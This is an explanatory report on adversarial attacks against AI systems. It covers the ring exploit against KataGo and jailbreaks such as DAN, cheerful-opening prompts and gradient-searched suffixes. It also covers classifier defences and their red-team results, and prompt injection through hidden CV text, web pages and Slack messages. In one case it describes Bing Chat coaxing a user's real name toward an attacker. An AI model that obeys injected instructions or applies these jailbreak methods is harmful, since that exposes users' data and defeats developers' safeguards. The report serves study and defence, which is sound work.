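Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More search did help KataGo, which found a winning move with 500,000 visits in eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing one with 1,600. But an adversary trained against deeper search also prepared its captures further ahead. It captured the ring about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary facing less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still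 chose a losing move in all five.

### How this differs from an altered image

The adversary in Go can only place stones or pass, like any other player, whereas someone attacking an image classifier alters the model's input directly. The result of a game is also beyond dispute, unlike the correct label for a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat that has been altered until it no longer looks like one.

KataGo, the victim, is also far better than people at ordinary Go, and the adversary is far worse than KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, and a public copy that played over 2,300 games online ranked at about beginner level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human novice, and a human novice beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors.

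In theory, self-play should prevent such weaknesses, because the program trains against an opponent that exploits its mistakes. Idealised versions of the method provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real self-play falls short of this. KataGo met only opponents that played as it did, and large rings are normally very rare.

People can use the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed two free stones to win a match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had five hours for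 the deciding game, KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and the two sides mostly contested territory without fierce fighting. Unlike Shin, who won through skill at Go, Pelrine relied on knowing about the ring.

Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either, and people have since used rings to beat several more programs.

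### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games, even when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, after which the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

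*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. By then KataGo's developers had added positions found by online players, and games started from these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of practice games. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network with a different attack. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Wu added examples of that attack and of a new ring attack to the training, but the researchers beat the next version, from May 2024, with a larger, oblong ring.

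The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. At the end, the researchers also trained a separate adversary that had not been part of the nine rounds.

For the third defence, the researchers changed the design of the network. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning it processed the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. They therefore trained a new player from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that the new player reached the level of the best humans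 with 32,768 visits.

New adversaries beat all three. The last column compares the computing used to train the adversary with the computing used to train its victim:

| Defence | Visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
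| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because it includes all the computing used to train the original adversary and because the transformer player had received little training. Adapting the original adversary to beat that player took about three-quarters as much computing as training the player.

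The defences made attacks less reliable. The May 2024 network lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits, while the undefended one had lost 82% with fifteen times as much search. The separate adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. The defence also weakened the nine-round program in ordinary play, where it lost 66% of games to the network it started from, although Go does not require a trade-off between normal strength and robustness.

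Tseng and colleagues also set a stricter standard, called human robustness. A program fails it if, at some point in a lost game, a person of ordinary skill taking over for a few moves would consistently have turned the loss into a win. All the defended programs failed. Amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time, and the different rings look much alike to people, but what the networks learned about one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

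### Whether a bigger effort would work

Nobody has proved that the weakness must remain. Perfect play exists in Go, even though no computer can calculate it, and the rules never change, so developers can generate as many practice attacks as their computing power allows. The defences of 2024 trained on only a small share of the attacks that could have been generated. Training a program to resist a known attack took little computing, but in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, and they propose looking for faster ways to find them. Wang and colleagues had also thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

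The same facts support a gloomier reading. If developers cannot secure a program in a game with fixed rules, a narrow choice of moves and unlimited practice, they will probably have more trouble securing one in messier settings. The networks also trained on many examples of a shape that amateurs learn easily and still misjudged new versions of it, which is a reason to doubt that more examples alone would be enough.

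Later work on Go has not settled whether the weakness can be fixed. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and cut the success rate of the original ring attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, and KataGo's history shows that resistance to an old attack is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. KataGo gained a transformer network in 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That is an improvement in ordinary playing strength, and the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect a transformer alone to remove the weakness.

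Another proposal is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two such methods in a fighting game. A specially trained opponent generally beat the resulting agents less often than it beat an agent trained alone, but human players could still win fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run per agent, but like the Go results, it suggests that ordinary playing strength is a poor guide to robustness.

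### Longer reasoning and larger models

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which is their version of search. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) let two OpenAI models reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. This lowered the success rate of many kinds of attack, in many cases to nearly zero, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If attackers could read it, longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation.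 Most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. As with KataGo, extra computation at decision time is a useful mitigation.

The evidence on whether general capability makes models more robust is more mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless developers trained them for safety. Extra computing helped attackers more than it helped adversarial training in every model tested, although the trend suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage. In a large public contest to attack AI agents, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent link between a model's capability and its resistance. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three recent Claude models for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak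 Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and found that robustness did not improve steadily from one to the next. Fixed disguises for harmful requests had almost stopped working, and most attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's answers.

The best evidence for the hope comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. Success depended on the gap in general ability between attacker and target, and attackers lost their advantage once the target was more capable than they were. The study extrapolates that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve.

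The adversary that beat KataGo seems to contradict this, because it was far weaker at Go than KataGo. But it had practised one narrow skill in about a million games, nearly all of them against versions of KataGo, whereas the attackers in the jailbreak study relied on general ability. A widening gap in ability may therefore protect a model from people who improvise but leave it exposed to anyone who can train an attacker against a copy of it.

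## Jailbreaks: from patching prompts to raising the attacker's cost

Chatbots face both people who improvise attacks and programs that search for them, but the people came first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing prompts on social media that got it to answer requests it would normally refuse. One of the best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), told the model to play a character with no rules. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, people could add the same text to almost any forbidden request, including requests about hacking, weapons or sexual content. That made DAN a universal jailbreak, as opposed to a narrow one, which works for only one or a few requests.

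Developers blocked the prompts they knew about, mostly by training their models to refuse them. Some tried adding their own instructions to the user's prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an early instruction telling a model that web browsing was disabled, which users overrode by writing that it was enabled. Each fix addressed particular wording, so users only had to find other wording that worked.

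### Why safety training left gaps

By the spring of 2023, developers had trained their models extensively to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks still worked.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train a model to produce likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt might ask the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The model complies because this looks like a harmless instruction about style, and text that begins this way hardly ever goes on to refuse.

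The other cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns rare languages, ciphers and file formats from the enormous amount of text in its initial training. Later training in refusal uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual encoding but fail to refuse it.

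Wei and his colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and had GPT-4 generate another 317. The attacks succeeded on all 32 of the developers' requests, which past safety training was meant to cover, and on over 96% of the requests overall. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, even an inaccurate one.

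The evidence for competing objectives is fairly direct. When the researchers replaced the cheerful opening with a plain "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working. Another attack gave the model rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal, and reversing those rules produced no forbidden answers. The case for mismatched generalisation relies more on inference, since outsiders could not inspect the training data to see what it lacked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for that idea from attacks that combine several techniques, each of which a model can resist on its own.

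Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because size does not resolve a conflict between training aims, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training may not cover. They concluded that jailbreaks "may be inherent to existing safety training methods". This argument was based on how developers built models in 2023 and was not a proof about every possible model. They recommended that safeguards be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter cannot recognise a harmful request written in a code that only the model can read.

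### Attacks found by computer

People wrote all of these attacks by hand. A few weeks later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically. Their method searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that makes a model more likely to begin complying when someone adds it to a harmful request. As with images, the attacker uses the gradient to estimate which changes will help. But a token of text can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the program tries many replacements and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, the search usually runs for 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials for a string of only 20 tokens.

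The search needs access to a model's weights, so Zou and his colleagues ran it on freely available models, looking for strings that worked on many requests and on more than one model. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see. They counted a request as answered if any of several strings worked, and by that measure they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The low rate on Claude 2 shows that the strings did not transfer reliably to every model, but it doesn't show how well Claude 2 would have resisted a search run directly on it.

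The researchers told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the attack before publishing. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in August 2023 that the companies had blocked the strings in the paper but had not found a general way to stop such attacks. The search could produce new strings as needed, so blocking known ones was even less adequate than it had been against jailbreaks written by people.

### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

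Researchers proposed many defences over the next two years, and usually tested them on collections of old jailbreaks or on automatic attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. They chose twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work.

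The defences covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and fell into four groups:

| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
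| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show how much the earlier tests had missed. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the same set succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time.

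Most of the automatic attacks used a language model to write a candidate prompt and revise it based on the defended system's response. One version also trained the attacking model on its successes. The resulting prompts were ordinary readable text, and many contained nothing obviously harmful for a filter to detect. The defences trained on known attacks failed much as early image defences had. Only methods like Mądry's, which generate new attacks throughout training, had given image models lasting protection.

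People did even better than the automatic search. More than 500 entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In a selection of cases where the researchers could compare the two, people succeeded every time and the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favors people because it counts a win by any one of several hundred entrants, but real systems also face many attackers.

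Ten of the twelve defences were tested against prompt injection, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, so the study provides less evidence about jailbreak defences than its title suggests. The attackers were also allowed a great deal of computing power, and the automatic search against filters received each filter's confidence score, which a company could withhold. Nasr and his colleagues allowed all this because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, regardless of the effort required. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day isn't secure in the cryptographic sense. They still recommended filters as one useful layer, since filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

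### Making jailbreaks expensive

Companies had meanwhile begun trying to increase the effort an attack requires. Anthropic wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its defence might not prevent every universal jailbreak, but that the few that got through should take far more effort to find.

The defence concentrates on universal jailbreaks because the attacker the company feared most was someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason in *Constitutional Classifiers* that such a person would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. If a process had ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that partial answers are useless and that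 success at one step does not help with the next. In the paper's own model, which gives some credit for partial answers, the safeguards could still reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. Sharma and colleagues call this model illustrative, and a real attacker could also look elsewhere for the missing steps.

Anthropic's defence surrounds the main model with safety classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The developers build them as follows:

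1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is allowed and what is forbidden. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for instance, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Programs multiply these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
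4. The developers add harmless questions written by contractors, so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.
5. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second gives a new score after every token, and can cut off an answer partway through.

If a new kind of danger appears, the developers can add it to the constitution and generate new examples. Language models write most of these examples, so the classifiers can train on far more varied attacks than people could write by hand. The answer classifier checks what the model produces, however strange the prompt was, which is why Sharma and colleagues list the automatic method of 2023 among the attacks it helps to stop.

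### What the tests of 2025 found

Anthropic tested two versions. It invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, the most successful participant got six of the ten, using several jailbreaks.

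That prototype would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, was also disappointed by the standard of success, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that in several of the best reports, the attackers exploited the grading, either by asking a vaguer and more innocent question or by eliciting answers so long that they included some of the expected terms.

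The improved version was designed to block information about chemical weapons, and the company tested it automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with classifiers 4.4% did. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, although refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more. Running the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. The drop in successful attacks is impressive, but the set of prompts was fixed. Some were designed to get past classifiers, but none were adapted in response to what these classifiers blocked.

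In a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, attackers could adjust their methods as they went. The 339 participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, over roughly 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

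Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on whatever got through. These are good reasons to expect jailbreaking to take more effort in real use, but a determined entrant still found a universal jailbreak within a week.

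### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for attacks that the old system missed. They found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or have the model answer in substitute words that meant nothing without the question. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, so it could miss what the two sides meant together.

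These attacks make the model reason less well, because it has to unscramble the request and disguise its answer. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Somebody who gets past the classifiers may therefore get worse advice. But the drop was much smaller under one attack than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find new ones that impair the model's reasoning less.

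The new system reads questions and answers together and checks them in two stages to save computation. First, a probe scores every conversation by applying a simple formula to numbers the main model calculates as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the model calculates those numbers anyway. When the score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than two similar classifiers would.

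Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing, relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
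| Two separate classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because attackers found so few serious weaknesses. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they found one. The questions and the rules for paying participants also changed during the series of tests. Refusals fell less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but its own table lists the old system's rate as only 0.073%.

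Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That result calls for caution, because whether a test finds one depends partly on who takes part. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-classifier system either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

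### How long it takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards for several leading companies and measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to break the first system and get help with biological misuse, using a method that was already public. The second system took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

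The same report states that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. Progress was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies put most of their effort into biology, where a strict filter would block fewer legitimate requests by mistake. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company has put into its defences.

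In February 2026 the institute developed an automated attack that learns from a protected system's responses and needs no access to its internals. CNAS considers this the start of a period when jailbreaks were easier to find. In April the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June after the US government objected to a reported narrow jailbreak, the institute needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks.

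The figures of 10 minutes, 7 hours and 6 hours do not form a single trend, because the 2025 comparison concerned biology and the GPT-5.5 test concerned hacking, where a defence has to let through much legitimate security work. Expert hours also leave out the time spent building an automated tool, which may take months but then save time on every later system.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

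All of these defences try to stop a model from outputting information it has learned. They offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone with a copy of the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing and run it without the classifiers. The developer cannot fix copies that other people already have, or ban the people who use them. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

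A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to put the knowledge back by further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

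Filtering training data comes closer to a fix than any classifier, because a prompt cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks. It is still a mitigation, since the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, and an attacker with enough data and computing power can presumably teach a model anything. The filtered models were also small by the standards of 2025, and a more capable one might work out some of what was left out of its training data. The UK AI Security Institute described the evidence for filtering as early and considered it unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice.

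Filtering probably works better for some dangers than others. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it draws on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming. Instructions for producing a particular pathogen depend more on specialised facts, which a developer can more easily find and delete.

### Progress, or failure postponed

The same UK results support two different judgements. The UK government described them as "huge strides", while acknowledging that people could still bypass the safeguards of every system tested. On this view, the extra effort an attack now takes matters most. Far fewer people can spend seven expert hours inventing a new attack than can spend ten minutes copying an old one, and those who do may end up with a less capable model. The institute argues that strong defences on the best models can also give governments and companies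 time to prepare before others develop the same abilities more cheaply and perhaps without safeguards.

Sceptics can point out that every defence has eventually failed, and that breaking one still takes little time or money. Ciphers are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has, but any serious criminal group could get seven hours of an expert's time. In February 2025, prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 attracted people who beat a leading company's defence in six or seven days. A universal jailbreak also has to be found only once. If the finder publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort, so the hours it took to find are a poor guide to how many people can use it. CNAS therefore proposes judging a jailbreak partly by how widely others could obtain or reproduce it.

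CNAS also holds that every model is vulnerable in principle, because a model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples and can only approximate it. The tests support only the weaker claim that nobody has yet built a system that skilled attackers could not break. Researchers have proved the stronger claim for some kinds of filter, under particular assumptions.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak matters more when the jailbreak stops working soon afterwards. If the developer notices and blocks it within a day, the next attacker has to find a new one. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue the search while the model was in use. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a mitigation and tests again. Developers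 were already patching individual prompts in 2022, but they now also use classifiers that make each new jailbreak harder to find. They can't patch downloaded copies of open-weight models, so a jailbreak that works on one of those copies will work for as long as anyone keeps the file.

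## Prompt injection: from a coding mistake to a permanent risk

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but more often the victim in prompt injection, where the hostile text sits in an email, web page or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. Programmers who discussed the problem in 2022 compared it to SQL injection, and some hoped for a similar fix. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had joined the NCSC's David C in warning that there might never be a complete fix.

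### How the problem got its name

The AI security company Preamble privately reported the flaw before it had a name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a way to subvert GPT-3, the language model OpenAI then sold to developers. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent more examples the next day and kept its report private until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits the report to Jon Cefalu.

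By then the flaw was already public, because Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter on 11 September. In one, Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that direction and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks and an instruction to carry on translating regardless.

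The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed calling this prompt injection. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into a single string, just as careless programmers do with SQL. Willison thought the solution might look like a parameterised query, with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another, but had "no idea how feasible" that would be. A reader then pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted an instruction and an input separately. Injection through the input still worked, and separate parameters do little to prevent it if the model treats the contents of both in the same way.

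On 15 September 2022, a recruitment start-up launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to make threats and absurd accusations. A day later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) explained that this flaw was more worrying than older ones because automated tests could never prove that a defence would block every attack. A defence that worked 99% of the time would fail as soon as somebody found the remaining 1%, and anyone who could write a sentence could look for it. Developers would also have to start again with each new version of the model, because it might interpret the same prompt differently.

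Willison still hoped that model makers would offer a clean separation, but would be convinced only by formal research. In a note added to the original post in April 2023, Willison wrote that separate parameters now looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture of language models.

The hope had good precedents. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) cites early payphones, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. A 2,600-hertz tone signalled that the caller had hung up, and people made free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce it. Phone companies eventually stopped this by giving the control signals a separate channel. SQL injection and several other flaws had the same cause and remedy, and *StruQ* called separation "the natural solution" for language models too.

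### A CV with hidden text

Suppose that a recruiter uses an assistant built like this:

```
prompt = "Score from 1 to 10 how well this CV meets our requirements: " + cv
model.run(prompt)
```

A model that scores CVs for a recruiter might give an ordinary one a 4. A dishonest candidate adds a line in tiny white type that tells the model to disregard its task and answer 10. The recruiter doesn't notice the line, but the software that extracts the CV's text includes it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's in one sequence of tokens, and may well follow the candidate's. If the model reads all the applications together, the candidate can also tell it to ignore anyone who has worked for a particular company.

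Safety training does not help here, because printing the number 10 is harmless. Chen, Piet and their co-authors note that, for the same reason, filters designed to stop jailbreaks cannot catch such an attack. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is unremarkable from the account holder but an attempted theft in a stranger's email. A defence therefore has to work out who is asking and what that person is entitled to ask for. Innocent documents can also cause trouble, since a model may act on instructions that the writer meant for a human reader.

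### Attacks through other people's text

Most early examples of prompt injection involved users attacking the application they were using. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could also target other people's assistants by planting instructions in text a model was likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection, and compared processing untrusted text with a language model to running a stranger's program on one's own computer.

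The researchers tested the idea on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, so the researchers hid instructions in a page where a visitor would not see them. In one session, the instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. When the user asked about the weather, Bing Chat answered and then asked about the user's plans for the next day. After learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. Once it had the name, it pressed the user to follow a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The researchers had given it only the goal and had not told it how to persuade the user.

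In a mock email client, an injected message got the model to read the address book and forward the message to everyone in it, like a computer worm. In another test, the model saved part of the attack in its long-term memory and reinfected itself in a later session. Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat let through prompts in web pages that it would have blocked if a user had typed them. These demonstrations did not measure how often the attacks worked. An attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside large applications.

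Commercial products were vulnerable in the same way. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, which searches a workplace's messages to answer questions. An attacker with no access to a private channel could post an instruction in a public one. When a colleague asked about something confidential, Slack AI retrieved both the secret and the instruction, and wrote a link with the secret encoded in it. Clicking the link sent the secret to the attacker.

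### Teaching models whom to obey

Developers could not make a model separate instructions from data by design, so they tried to teach it the difference or at least help it notice. The simplest attempts changed only the text given to the model. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft called their set of such techniques spotlighting. A developer can put markers at each end of the untrusted text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole text so that it looks nothing like the developer's instructions. The developer then uses the prompt to tell the model not to obey anything presented that way.

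The team tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each containing a version of one simple attack that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded at least half the time. Markers at each end roughly halved that rate, the special character cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so the team recommended encoding only for more capable models. They advised against relying on end markers because an attacker who learned what the markers were could insert copies of them.

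StruQ reserved certain markers for separating the instruction from the data and filtered any copies out of the data, so that an attacker could not forge them. It then trained a model on examples in which the data contained extra instructions and the correct response ignored them. Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but automated attacks did better. The success rate of an attack in which a language model wrote and refined the injection fell from 97% to 9%, while that of the gradient-based search that Zou and colleagues had published in 2023 fell only from 97% to 58%. The paper described StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

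OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used more than two levels, ranking the developer's message above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returned, such as search results. The model still had to follow some lower-level instructions. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to, but should not obey an instruction to sell a car for a dollar. The researchers therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-level instructions only when they were consistent with the higher-level ones. For text found while browsing, they settled for a cruder rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction.

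Resistance to attack rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack not in the training data. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini, although Wallace and colleagues had written that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

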